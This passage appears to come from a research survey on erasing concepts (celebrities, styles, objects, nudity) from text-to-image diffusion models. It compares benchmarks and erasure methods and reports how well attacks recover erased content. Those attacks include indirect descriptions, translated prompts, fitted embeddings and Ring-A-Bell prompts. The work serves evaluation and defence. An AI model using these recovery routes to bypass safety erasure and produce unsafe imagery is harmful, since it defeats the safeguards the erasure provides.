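The sample prompts for celebrities and styles name the person or painter, while those for unsafe content mostly describe scenes. A method that works by suppressing a name therefore has an easier task with celebrities and styles. Moon and colleagues also trained a separate model to erase each celebrity and each style, but trained a single model to erase nudity, violence and disturbing content together. Ren and colleagues found that the number of targets can make a large difference. SLD left a fictional character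 in 8% of images when it was the only target, and in 75% when there were 100 targets.

The detector may matter even more. Moon and colleagues scored images with Q16, which flags inappropriate content of any kind, and found that UCE had no measurable effect on nudity. In Six-CD, which used NudeNet, UCE removed 87% of nudity. Both teams used the original code or settings, so the detector and the joint erasure are the most likely explanations.

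MACE's result for nudity is poor even though the erasure badly damaged the model. The model's score for ordinary captions on ImageReward, which measures how well images suit their captions, fell from 0.17 to −1.40.

HUB's style scores may partly reflect subject matter. Its detector, a vision-language model, compared each image with three that the original model had made from the same prompt, and decided whether it showed the same style. Some prompts include the painter as a figure in the scene. In one printed example, Manet sits at a café, and the detector's output lists the man's beard, hat and clothes as evidence of his style. The detector also wrongly found a style in 4.7% of images during a separate check, so Receler's raw rate of 3.8% could consist entirely of false positives.

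### A weak attack on faces and styles

HUB also includes 1,000 prompts per target from Ring-A-Bell. When divided by the original model's rate under the same attack, the results are within nine percentage points of those for ordinary prompts in every case but one. Receler, for example, still left 6% of styles and about a third of the nudity. The exception is MACE, whose figure for nudity falls from 77% to 35%.

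The attack worked badly even on the original model, so this result isn't evidence of robust erasure. Compared with ordinary prompts, Ring-A-Bell lowered the original model's detection rate from 63% to 44% for celebrities and from 64% to 34% for styles, though it raised the rate for nudity from 52% to 62%. Taylor Swift appeared in 74% of the original model's images from ordinary prompts but in only 6% of those from Ring-A-Bell, and Buzz Lightyear's rate fell from 87% to 4%. These rates are too low for the attack to test whether an eraser has removed either concept.

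Moon and colleagues report that every method kept celebrities below 5% under attack and that most struggled with unsafe content. Part of this contrast arises because the Ring-A-Bell attack is stronger on some concepts than on others, but the gap between celebrities and nudity remains after normalisation and is also present without the attack.

### Variation within a type

HUB's separate results for each target show that Van Gogh is a poor proxy for other painters. Measured as a share of the original model's rate, his style was among the four easiest of the ten to remove under all seven methods, and the easiest under four. Warhol's was the hardest under all seven. ESD left Van Gogh's style at 4% of its original rate and Warhol's at 49%.

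Testing Warhol alone would have led to a different conclusion about styles and nudity. His style persisted more than nudity under SLD, Ablating Concepts and ESD, and as much as nudity under Selective Amnesia. The subject-matter problem could explain part of this persistence, since people associate Warhol with soup cans and portraits of film stars as much as with his use of colour. But the other painters vary too. Under ESD, 22% of Picasso and Frida Kahlo remained, compared with 6% of Cézanne.

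Celebrities vary less because most methods remove nearly all of them. ESD is the exception, leaving Taylor Swift in 7% of images and Leonardo DiCaprio in 29%. Which celebrities are hardest to remove also depends on the method. Elon Musk was one of the easiest for ESD, but Receler left him in 5.8% of images and eight of the other nine celebrities in less than 1% each.

One laboratory's figure may be a poor predictor of another's, as the results for Swift show. After erasure with ESD, and before any attack, she still appeared in 4.8% of images in HUB and 38% in the VisualErase tests. The two teams used different prompts and possibly different variants of ESD. The 33-point gap is larger than the range across HUB's ten celebrities.

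The easiest unsafe content to remove also depends on the erasure method. Of HUB's three unsafe targets (nudity, violence and disturbing content), nudity was the easiest to remove for SLD, Ablating Concepts, ESD and Receler, but the hardest for UCE, Selective Amnesia and MACE. With ESD, 43% of nudity remained, compared with 51% of violence and 62% of disturbing content. Several benchmarks report an average over "unsafe" concepts, which can therefore make nudity look more or less persistent than it is.

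### Prompts that describe the target without naming it

Someone who wants a picture of a dog from a model that no longer responds to "dog" could describe the animal instead. *EMMA* is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests this systematically. Wei and colleagues prompted each model with the target's name, the name fused to another word (as in "cutecat"), synonyms, and short and long descriptions that avoid the name. ChatGPT generated the synonyms and descriptions. The test needs no access to the model's internals and no prompt optimisation, so it is closer than any optimised attack to what a determined but untrained user might do.

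The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the target, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three erasure methods. These percentages are converted from Wei and colleagues' results, which give the share of images without the target.

| Target and prompt | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Objects, synonym | 59.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
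| Objects, long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |
| Celebrities, name | 89.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Celebrities, long description | 7.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Styles, name | 67.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Styles, long description | 10.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Unsafe content, name | 52.9 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Unsafe content, long description | 39.4 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 34.5 |

The gap between ordinary and indirect prompts is largest for objects. MACE suppresses an object almost completely when the prompt names it, but a long description brings it back in 29.5% of images. With ESD, the rate rises from 10.3% to 38.3%. Fusing the object's name to another word hardly raises the rate (2.2% with MACE), and synonyms recover objects more often than fused names but less often than long descriptions. In earlier tests, optimised prompts rarely recovered objects such as the tench from adversarially trained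 models, but nobody has tested those models on EMMA's descriptions.

The object results depend on a detector that is less accurate on images from erased models. Wei and colleagues checked it by hand on four objects (a bicycle, a backpack, a cat and a fire hydrant). It was right for 97% of the original model's images, but for only 65% to 70% of those from models erased with ESD, UCE and MACE. These errors may make the measured rates too high or too low. The rise from 1.4% to 29.5% is probably partly real, since the other two methods also show a rise, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

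The description test is almost useless for measuring how well celebrities have been erased, because the original model produced the right person in only 4% of images from short descriptions and 7.5% from long ones. An eraser that did very little could therefore score 98% "erased" on such prompts. The descriptions were clear enough for four native English speakers, choosing among five names, to identify the celebrity from 93% of them. Stable Diffusion seems to connect a celebrity's face with the name and with little else that a person would say about them. That would make a face easy to block in text prompts, but we can't infer from this whether it could be recovered with fitted embeddings or inverted images, which don't depend on the name.

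Styles are an intermediate case. People chose the right artist for 80% of the descriptions, but the original model produced a recognisable style from only 10.9% of the long ones. ESD left 41% of that rate, UCE 55% and MACE 63%. When the prompt named the painter, the same methods left 3%, 7% and 5%. Relative to the original model, descriptions restore styles more than objects under UCE and MACE (34% and 38% for objects), but less under ESD (50% for objects). In absolute terms, a description of Van Gogh's work will seldom produce his style from either an erased model or the original.

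With unsafe content, the erasers fail in both conditions. When the prompt named the category, 35% to 71% of the original rate remained, and with long descriptions, 74% to 88% remained. Wei and colleagues' main results average over seven categories from I2P, which include hate, harassment and illegal activity as well as sexual content. Six-CD and HUB suggest that with ESD, at least, nudity would score better than this average.

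### How the benchmarks rank the four types

When prompts name the target, faces are generally among the easier concepts to remove. They were easier to remove than objects under nine of ten methods in Six-CD, and easier than styles or nudity under all seven in HUB. In EMMA, they were easier than objects under ESD and UCE, while MACE removed both almost entirely. Across the benchmarks, unsafe content as a group was the hardest to remove, although nudity was often the easiest part of it.

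Styles rank differently in HUB and *EMMA*. In HUB they fall between faces and nudity, with 57% remaining after UCE and 31% after MACE. In *EMMA*, the same methods left 7% and 5%, so styles look nearly as easy to remove as faces. The benchmarks also use different prompts and detectors. HUB's prompts are varied sentences full of the painter's typical subjects, while *EMMA*'s follow one template. HUB's detector compares an image with examples of the style, while *EMMA*'s assigns it to one of 129 styles and so doesn't count an image that merely resembles the right one.

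In their 2025 work on minimalist erasure, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that styles were the easiest type of concept to erase from FLUX and that small inappropriate objects were harder. But their detector recognised only 37% of the unmodified generator's styles, so a much smaller drop in detection was enough to make styles seem erased. The result on small objects is more interesting because it suggests that a target's size in the picture could matter independently of its type, which none of the three larger benchmarks tests.

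Erasing one style can also damage others, which a low success rate for the erased style doesn't show. Wei and colleagues checked whether each edited model could still produce other, randomly chosen targets of the same type. After erasing a style, the success rate for other styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3% with ESD and to 39.7% with UCE. Erasing a celebrity with ESD barely affected other celebrities (78.7% to 78.1%), and erasing an object lowered the rate for other objects only from 94.4% to 87.8%. ESD and UCE therefore seem to remove a painter's style partly by weakening the model's ability to produce painting styles in general. This damage isn't inevitable, since MACE removed the named style almost as well and kept the rate for other styles at 62.4%.

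A researcher's training settings can easily produce an apparent difference between concept types, as the results for Ablating Concepts show. In HUB, 4% of celebrities and 65% of styles remained after erasure with this method. The order was reversed in EMMA, where 32% of celebrities and 20% of styles remained. For HUB, Moon and colleagues trained the method for longer and changed the learning rate when erasing celebrities, but kept the original settings for styles. That choice probably explains much of HUB's result for faces, and is unrelated to how the model represents a face.

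### Names, templates and languages

A benchmark can only show that a concept is recoverable through the kinds of prompts it includes. Six-CD uses four sentence templates for every celebrity, object and style. UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of stylised images, covers styles and objects. Moon and colleagues count one prompt per concept in it, and Wei and colleagues list it as testing only explicit names. HUB has thousands of prompts, but they vary the scene much more than the way they refer to the target.

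*EMMA* is the most extensive of these benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues omit the synonym test for celebrities and styles on the grounds that proper names lack synonyms. Prompts can still refer to people and styles indirectly, through a singer's nickname, an actor's famous role or a painter's famous picture. The title of a well-known painting might elicit a style that a description of its brushwork doesn't, and a film role might do the same for an actor's face. Descriptions fail even on the original model, so prompts using titles and roles would be a proper indirect test of these two types.

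Translating prompts is another way to recover erased concepts that takes no skill. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per target into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. With translated prompts, the original model became worse at styles (64% to 44%) and nudity (52% to 30%) but slightly better at celebrities (63% to 69%), presumably because a celebrity's name stays the same in translation. Most erasure methods still suppressed celebrities when the prompts were translated. With Ablating Concepts, however, Taylor Swift appeared in 2% of images from English prompts and 44% from translated ones, and Tom Cruise went from under 1% to 38%, while the other eight celebrities stayed below 10%.

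The jump appeared in all five languages, so one bad set of translations can't explain it. It is still strange, because the name is the same in each language. Either the erasure depended on the English words around the name, or Moon and colleagues tested the wrong model files for these two people. If the first explanation is right, the model would have passed an English-only benchmark even though it generates Swift's likeness from Spanish prompts.

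These benchmarks provide the least information about variation within nudity. HUB has ten painters and *EMMA* has 79 objects, but each benchmark treats nudity or sexual content as a single target. A researcher could divide it, for example into classical sculpture, life drawing and photographs, and measure each separately. Until someone does, comparing nudity with another type means comparing one concept with a group whose members differ by as much as Van Gogh and Warhol do.

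## Evidence from inside the model on broad and narrow concepts

Typed prompts often recover nudity more easily than a church or a painter's style. One explanation is that nudity is a broad concept, built from features that the model also needs for ordinary bodies. This explanation combines two separate claims. The first is that many words, scenes and visual forms lead to nudity, so an eraser that blocks most of these routes will probably miss a few. The second is that nudity is entangled with content the model must keep, meaning that the two share internal features. If the model draws nude and clothed people with the same features, an eraser has to leave those features in place to avoid spoiling pictures of people.

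Either claim could be true without the other. There are many routes to "vehicle", but a model might generate vehicles with features that it uses for little else. A film star has one name, but the model generates his face with features that it uses for every face. A defender could deal with extra routes by searching for more of them, but more searching would not help when features are entangled with other concepts in this way.

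### A toy calculation

Suppose that an eraser leaves each route to a concept open with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ routes survives is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

If each route to a concept had an independent 5% chance of surviving erasure, the chance that at least one survived would be 14% for a concept with 3 routes and 79% for one with 30. These numbers are invented for illustration. The example shows only that an eraser could work equally well on every route and still fail much more often on a broad concept.

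Most of that gap depends on the routes being independent. If the 30 routes fell into three groups of ten, and the routes in each group were always open or closed together, the chance of at least one staying open would be 14% again. If all 30 ran through one shared feature, it would be 5%. Milder dependence also narrows the gap. Suppose nine erasures in ten go well and leave each route open with probability 0.01, while the tenth goes badly and leaves each open with probability 0.41. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of at least one route staying open is 33% with 30 routes and 11% with 3.

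Dependence can also raise the chance, to as much as 15% for 3 routes and 100% for 20 or more, if blocking one word tends to push the concept onto another. The number of words for nudity therefore matters less than how many of those words lead to separate places in the model.

### Routes to narrow concepts

*SuMa*, which introduces an erasure method of the same name, includes a small experiment on this kind of dependence. SuMa fits a learned embedding to the target, erases it, fits another to what remains, and so on. The team took three embeddings found in this way for one target and erased one of them with Ablating Concepts. The other two still worked. They then computed the embedding $e$ that came closest to all three, $x_1$ to $x_3$, in the keys and values of every cross-attention layer $i$:

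$$e = \arg\min_e \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert W_k^i e - W_k^i x_j \rVert^2 + \lVert W_v^i e - W_v^i x_j \rVert^2$$

Erasing $e$ removed all three routes, even though removing any one of them left the others working. The routes were therefore distinct but closely related, much like a group in the toy calculation. Erasing $e$ did not protect the model against UnlearnDiffAtk or newly fitted embeddings, so other routes remained.

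*SuMa* also included images from five rounds of fitting and erasing for ten narrow targets. In the first four rounds, the embeddings still carried a good deal of information about every target. By the fifth, three celebrities, Van Gogh's style, the golf ball and Grumpy Cat (a cat famous from internet memes) had mostly disappeared, while the English springer, the garbage truck, Mickey Mouse and R2-D2 were still partly recognisable. So even a single named cat can be recovered by several routes, at least by someone who can fit embeddings. *SuMa* judged these images by eye. Nudity was not among the ten targets, so the experiment can't show whether it has more routes.

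Ordinary words can also make a model generate an object after its name has been erased. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased ten objects by name and then prompted for them with related words, such as "kitten" and "tabby" after erasing "cat". CLIP recognised the object in 90% of the images the original model generated from these words. After erasure, the rate was 68% with UCE, 51% with ESD, 39% with AdvUnlearn, 38% with MACE and 20% with Receler. When the prompt used the erased name itself, the rates ranged from 8% to 42%. Some of the related words name a kind of cat, so they test the concept's breadth more than synonymy. Either way, the contrast with nudity is less sharp than the explanation assumes.

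### How well a search captures nudity

Yin and colleagues examined concept structure more directly. While erasing a concept, S-GRACE runs four rounds of search and finds eight adversarial embeddings in each. They generated an image from each of the 32 embeddings and used CLIP to score how well it matched a short description of the concept. Nudity scored 27.7, compared with 22.6 for violence and 20.8 for illegal activity. The embeddings for violence and illegal activity strayed from the target in every round, which fits S-GRACE's much weaker resistance to attacks on those concepts. The search captured nudity well, as it did Picasso's style, the parachute and the garbage truck. This suggests that violence and illegal activity are diffuse concepts, while nudity is fairly compact.

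However, the score mixes how compact a concept is with how long it survives erasure. The church (20.2) and Van Gogh (21.1) also scored low, and Yin and colleagues explain that the first two rounds had almost completely erased them, leaving little to find. By the same reasoning, nudity's high score implies that plenty remained to be found in the later rounds.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids most of this problem. Yin and colleagues took three models from which ESD had only partly erased a concept and searched each for an embedding that restored it. They ran the search with 100, 10 and 1 random noise samples. Using fewer samples took less compute but made the search less thorough. The table gives CLIP scores for the resulting images.

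| Samples used | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 |
| 10 | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 |
| 1 | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 |

With 10 samples instead of 100, Van Gogh lost almost nothing, the church lost 0.9 points and nudity lost 2.8. Nudity would be expected to lose more if it took more varied forms, because a few samples would then cover less of it. This is probably the best evidence that nudity is internally broader than a church. But it comes from one model per concept, and the Van Gogh model had received 100 steps of erasure while the other two had received 500.

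The effect of breadth is less consistent within unsafe content. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nudity and violence involve concrete things such as body parts and blood, while horror depends on mood and is harder to erase by fine-tuning. Under Ring-A-Bell prompts, some methods fit this account. MACE removed 92% of nudity and of violence but 60% of horror, and SalUn removed 74% of nudity, 54% of violence and 34% of horror. Ablating Concepts, however, removed only 4% of nudity, compared with 39% of violence and 10% of horror. Of the 13 methods and settings tested, 7 removed less horror than nudity, about what chance would produce.

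### Where erasers find a concept

If nudity were spread through the model and a church were stored in one place, studies that locate concepts should show it. In the CeFlune paper, Li and colleagues review several of these studies, which locate concepts in widely different parts of the model. ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All score individual weights in the feed-forward layers by comparing what each contributes with and without the concept in the prompt, then prune weights based on those scores. NeurErase deactivates neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention during the early steps. RAZOR ranks modules of the text encoder. SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity into separate features, and selects those associated with the target.

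Each method identifies a place where an intervention can suppress a concept. That does not mean the concept is stored there, because generating it may depend on several parts of the model, and disrupting any of them can suppress it. In VisualErase, for example, Xiang and colleagues could remove Van Gogh's style by retraining either cross-attention or the layers outside it. Text-free inversion recovered the style in only 2% of cases after they retrained all the cross-attention matrices, and never after they retrained only the other layers. Retraining only the key and value matrices of cross-attention left the style open to inversion.

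The location of the retrained weights did affect the damage to other images. The key and value matrices contain the fewest weights of any set that Xiang and colleagues tried, about 19 million, yet retraining them raised FID from 14.0 to 21.1. Retraining self-attention, with 50 million weights, raised it only to 14.2.

CeFlune applies one procedure to every concept, which makes it a more promising tool for comparing them. For each linear layer $l$ and each step $t$, Li and colleagues compute a response

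$$a_l(t,q) = \psi(h^{\text{out}}_l) - \psi(h^{\text{in}}_l)$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $h^{\text{in}}_l$ and $h^{\text{out}}_l$ are the layer's input and output, and $\psi$ is the share of entries that are not negligible multiplied by the sum of their normalised sizes. They record the responses over a whole generation, once with a prompt for the concept and once with an empty prompt, and average over several random seeds. If the two series are not significantly correlated, they treat the layer as responsive to the concept and retrain it.

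Comparing with an empty prompt is a weak way to find the layers specific to nudity, because a layer that responds to people in general, or to almost any text, would also show a difference. Comparing a nude figure with a clothed one in the same pose would be a much better test of entanglement, because responses common to both would largely cancel out.

### Different layers for different concept types

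"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", which introduced ESD, recommends editing the cross-attention layers to erase named styles and the remaining layers to erase nudity. Chen and colleagues provide some support for this. Under Ring-A-Bell prompts, ESD-u, which edits the layers outside cross-attention, removed 44% of nudity, while ESD-x, which edits cross-attention, removed only 11%. For violence the figures were 15% and 18%, and for horror 17% and 11%. Editing outside cross-attention had a large advantage only for nudity, as one would expect of a concept that depends less on particular words. Chen and colleagues also found ESD-u unusually sensitive to its settings, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other versions.

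Xiang and colleagues used VisualErase to erase Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift with 1,000 updates each to the self-attention and cross-attention weights, 93.5 million in all. For nudity, they made 5,000 updates to only the most influential tenth of the weights outside cross-attention, about 82 million. They say they chose the weights this way to balance robustness against image quality.

Five times as many updates suggests that nudity was harder to remove cleanly, but this is weak evidence. The training sets also differed (109 image pairs for nudity, 50 for Swift and 1,000 for Van Gogh), and the designers chose the number of updates because it worked, so it doesn't directly measure difficulty. If researchers always edit nudity outside cross-attention, successful erasures will always seem to show that nudity is located there, which can reinforce the habit.

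### The SuMa ablation

Removing one of SuMa's two training losses gives a more controlled comparison of concept types. The first, the subspace loss, moves the cross-attention outputs of the target's fitted embeddings onto those of a similar but less specific concept. The other is the training loss from Ablating Concepts.

The first two columns of figures give attack success rates (%) with the subspace loss alone and with both losses. *SuMa* doesn't name the attack, but most of the rates with both losses match its results for learned embeddings. The last two columns give its UnlearnDiffAtk results on models that other methods had hardened.

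| Target | Subspace loss only | Both losses | R.A.C.E., UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 37 | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| Garbage truck | 29 | 3 | 19 | 18 |
| Golf ball | 34 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Elon Musk | 73 | 9 | 49 | 54 |
| David Beckham | 69 | 12 | 44 | 53 |
| Adam Lambert | 57 | 5 | 48 | 49 |
| Van Gogh | 76 | 5 | – | – |
| Mickey Mouse | 43 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
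| R2-D2 | 47 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Grumpy Cat | 38 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

With the subspace loss alone, attacks recovered the three celebrities and Van Gogh in 57% to 76% of cases and the three objects in 29% to 37%. Differences in the original model's rates can't explain the gap, because as a fraction of those rates under the learned-embedding attack, recovery is still about 0.4 for the objects and 0.6 to 0.8 for the celebrities. A person's likeness is about as narrow as a concept can be, so breadth can't explain why attacks recover celebrities more often than objects.

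Erased concepts might be recoverable because they are entangled with related ones. *SuMa* suggests that a fitted embedding rebuilds the target from what the model retains about related concepts. It reports that an embedding fitted to the modified model produced the erased celebrity in that model but not in the original, a result it found only for celebrities. If the embedding had restored access to a stored face, it should have worked in both models. Instead, it seems to have assembled the face from features specific to the modified model.

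Grumpy Cat doesn't fit this account well. Stable Diffusion can draw all sorts of cats, so an embedding should be able to assemble one particular cat in much the same way, yet Grumpy Cat returned only about as often as the English springer. Mickey Mouse and R2-D2, which share less with ordinary objects, returned slightly more often. Perhaps the model represents faces in finer detail than cats, but the experiment can't show that.

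The second loss brought every target below 20%. FID rose from 17.0 for the original model to between 17.8 and 18.6 for the objects and celebrities, and to about 22 for the three characters. By this measure, SuMa did little damage to general image quality when erasing objects and celebrities, despite any features the celebrities share with other faces.

In the hardened models, faces were again the easiest to recover. Typed prompts recovered the celebrities from AdvUnlearn in about half of cases, the objects in under a fifth and the characters hardly at all. With plain Ablating Concepts, the characters had been the easiest to recover, at 89% to 94%. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since Yin and colleagues recovered the garbage truck from AdvUnlearn in 2% of cases, while *SuMa* reports 18%. Even so, a narrow target with one name can be harder to recover than an object when the eraser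 trains against typed prompts.

### Nudity as the easier case

SuMa finds the less specific concept using embeddings from partway through the fitting, when they have captured a target's general character but not its details. It does not work well on nudity because the fitting reaches nudity almost at once, leaving no useful halfway stage. This fits the claim about routes, since a broad target is easy to reach, but a model trained on an enormous number of nude images might behave the same way.

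*SuMa* therefore tried pushing the target's outputs away from their old position instead of mapping them onto something else, which requires no halfway concept. It used the same approach on five targets, so the damage can be compared fairly. Removing nudity raised FID from 17.0 to 22.1, about the same as removing the English springer, a dog breed (22.0). FID rose to 21.3 for Elon Musk, 20.3 for Van Gogh and 25.4 for Grumpy Cat.

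They also tested Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which another team designed for unsafe content. DUO trains the model on pairs of images, one with the target and one edited to remove it, and teaches it to prefer the edited one. For nudity, the edited image shows the same person dressed. DUO reduced the success rate of learned embeddings to 7% for nudity, with FID at 17.6, but the rate remained 60% to 68% for objects, 71% to 75% for celebrities and 90% to 93% for the characters. This reverses the usual order, and NudeNet's false alarms can't explain the reversal, since they would raise the figure for nudity.

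The DUO paper explains this by comparing attention maps. The maps for the word "women" differ clearly between prompts for a naked and a dressed woman, so the training has a distinct difference to learn. The maps for Grumpy Cat and an ordinary cat barely differ. When the researchers replaced Grumpy Cat with a dog to create a clearer contrast, prompts for Siamese, Persian and Ragdoll cats also produced dogs. DUO's results suggest that Grumpy Cat is more entangled than nudity with what the model must keep.

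### Damage to pictures of people

General image quality could stay good while bodies suffered, so the entanglement claim needs measurements on people. Chen and colleagues used NudeNet to compare how much each method reduced two groups of exposed body parts. One contained breasts, genitals and buttocks, and the other contained parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. Their measure is the difference

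$$\text{GRD} = E_{\text{explicit}} - E_{\text{other}}$$

where each $E$ is the percentage of detections that the erasure removed. A high value means that the method concentrated on explicit anatomy.

No method was very selective. The medium setting of SLD scored highest, at 12.0 percentage points, followed by ESD-x at 10.3 and AdvUnlearn at 10.1. UCE scored 3.4, ESD-u −0.3 and SalUn −6.4, so SalUn removed a larger share of feet and bellies than of explicit anatomy. Chen and colleagues suggest that SalUn comes to associate the whole body with nudity because it learns from unsafe images.

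This is weaker evidence of entanglement than it looks, because exposed bellies also disappear when a model puts clothes on people, which is what an eraser should make it do. The measure is also a difference between two percentages, so it shrinks as erasure becomes more thorough and both get close to 100. SLD's score falls from 12.0 to 6.0 to 3.8 as its strength increases, and some of that fall must come from this limit. Counting misshapen or missing limbs in pictures of clothed people would be a more direct test of entanglement.

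Even taken at face value, the scores do not show that robust erasure has to be indiscriminate. ESD-u removed more nudity than ESD-x under attack and was less selective, which fits this claim. But AdvUnlearn removed 92% under the same attack and was one of the most selective methods.

### Damage by type of target

Yin and colleagues measured how well each erased model followed ordinary captions, many of which would normally produce images with people in them. The table, calculated from their results, shows how far each model's CLIPScore fell below the original model's 31.34, so higher numbers mean more damage.

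| Erasure method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GRACE | 1.90 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.04 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| ESD | 1.22 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.54 | 1.04 | 2.06 |
| R.A.C.E. | 1.92 | 0.61 | 1.73 | 2.34 | 1.95 | 3.87 |
| RECE | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Receler | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

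Erasing nudity did the most damage under S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn, the two methods that retrain the text encoder. Under the other four, which change the denoiser, erasing the garbage truck did more damage than erasing nudity, and under Receler nudity did the least damage of any target. (ESD has identical scores for the church and the tench on both quality measures, so one pair may be a copying error.) The extra damage from erasing nudity therefore seems to come from changing the text encoder, where words for nudity may sit close to words for people. If nudity were inseparable from ordinary bodies, the damage should appear whichever part of the model the eraser changed.

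Yin and colleagues also tried to cover more of the concept by doubling the number of adversarial embeddings in each round from 8 to 16. FID worsened from 15.0 to 16.0, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity fell from 12.7% to 12.0%. They interpret the higher FID as a sign that wider coverage distorts more of the surrounding content. But the drop in attack success amounts to one prompt out of 142, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the wider search actually blocked any ways to recover nudity.

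Damage to concepts that resemble the target is a more sensitive test. Amara and colleagues had each erased model generate such concepts, such as a tiger after erasing "cat" or Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP recognised correctly, averaged over ten erased objects, fifteen artists and eight targets with closely related kinds, such as koi for "goldfish". The figures for related kinds under ESD and UCE come from the paper's first version, *EraseBench* (2025).

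| Neighbours tested | Original | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 85 | 83 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Similar artists | 69 | 61 | 49 | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| Related kinds | 92 | 88 | 67 | 65 | 60 | 37 |

Styles are the most entangled concept type here. Receler kept about three-quarters of the original accuracy on similar objects but only a third on similar artists. Yet typed prompts almost never recover Van Gogh's style from Receler or AdvUnlearn, so entanglement can't be enough to make a concept recoverable.

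The two may still be linked through a trade-off. UnlearnDiffAtk recovers Van Gogh most often from the methods that best protect similar artists. Its success rate was highest for UCE, followed by MACE (56% in the tests by Xiang and colleagues), ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which is the same order as the columns above. Five methods from different laboratories are a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect from entanglement, since these erasers seem to have become more robust on Van Gogh by damaging other painters' styles.

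The same trade-off doesn't appear for objects. AdvUnlearn and Receler resist attacks on the erased church concept far better than ESD does, yet they damage similar objects no more than ESD does.

This suggests another explanation for nudity's position. Developers usually check an erased model on everyday captions, which often mention people but seldom mention painters. An eraser can therefore ruin Cézanne's style without anyone noticing, while developers quickly see damage to bodies and weaken the erasure to reduce it. Nudity may return partly because researchers penalise the side effects of removing it. This is speculative, but it would explain why the most entangled type of concept is not the most recoverable.

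### What would count against the explanation

If the claim about routes is right, recovery should rise with breadth when everything else stays fixed. A researcher could test this by erasing "Siamese cat", "cat" and "animal" with the same method, then attacking each with the same number of attempts and an equally strict detector. If "animal" returned no more often than "Siamese cat", breadth would be a poor explanation. Similarly, if nudity were divided into narrower targets, each should be easier to erase than the whole. SuMa's repeated rounds could also test the claim, since nudity should take more rounds to exhaust than a garbage truck.

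If nudity is entangled with bodies, a model can't lose one without getting worse at drawing the other. A decisive counterexample would be a model that resists prompts, learned embeddings and inversion for nudity but still draws people as well as the original does. VisualErase comes close. It resists attacks, and Xiang and colleagues report an unchanged CLIPScore and a rise in FID only from 14.0 to 15.5. But those scores come from everyday captions, which rarely call for much bare skin. The entanglement claim would survive if VisualErase blurred swimmers, wrestlers and medical drawings as it sometimes blurs nudity, but it would be hard to maintain if they came out normally.

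Concepts that take many forms also tend to appear in many training images, so even if breadth were linked to recovery, frequency could explain the link.

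## Evidence from training data on how often a concept was seen

A concept that appeared in a million training images may be harder to erase permanently than one that appeared in a thousand. Testing this requires knowing how many training images showed each concept and how much of the model's original rate of generating it an attack restores after erasure. No published test seems to compare the two for image generators. Erasure papers measure recovery without counting training images, and the main study that counts them doesn't test erasure.

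In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), Fuchi and Takagi guessed that common nouns resist erasure because the training data contain so many examples of them. Their later benchmark, *Erasing with Precision* (2025), gives the guess some support. They tested eleven erasure methods on six objects. Many methods failed on some or all of the cat, dog and frog, but did well on the tench, gas pump and golf ball. On a scale where a model scores zero if the named target still appears, ESD averaged 0.485 for the six objects and at least 0.95 for styles, characters and celebrities. Its object score is about what it would get if it failed on the cat, dog and frog and succeeded on the other three.

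Cats are surely more common than tench in the training data, but they also vary more in appearance and go by more names. Breadth could therefore explain the result just as well as frequency. The result also comes from ordinary prompts, so it shows which objects were hard to remove in the first place.

### Frequency and forgetting in language models

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested how the frequency of information in training data affects unlearning in language models. They invented 10,000 people, generated a biography of each, and trained four small GPT-2 models on the biographies. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about either this common group or a rare group, and checked whether the models could still complete the biographies.

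In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But the model that had unlearned the common group still completed that group's biographies about 20 percentage points more accurately than the model that had unlearned the rare group completed its own. This resembles recovery in an image generator, where a concept disappears from prompts that name it but returns through another input. The gap appeared at every model size and with two of the three unlearning methods. The third method taught the model to reply "I don't know", but biography completion stayed at 98% or more for both groups, so there was almost no forgetting to compare.

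Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They counted how often each country and its capital appeared close together in that data. The model forgot the rare pairs faster than the common ones.

Even the invented biographies do not completely isolate the effect of frequency. Each time the researchers repeated a biography, they drew a new sentence template for it, so the people who appeared more often also had their facts stated in more ways. Some of the 20-point gap could come from that variety of wording, which is a form of breadth.

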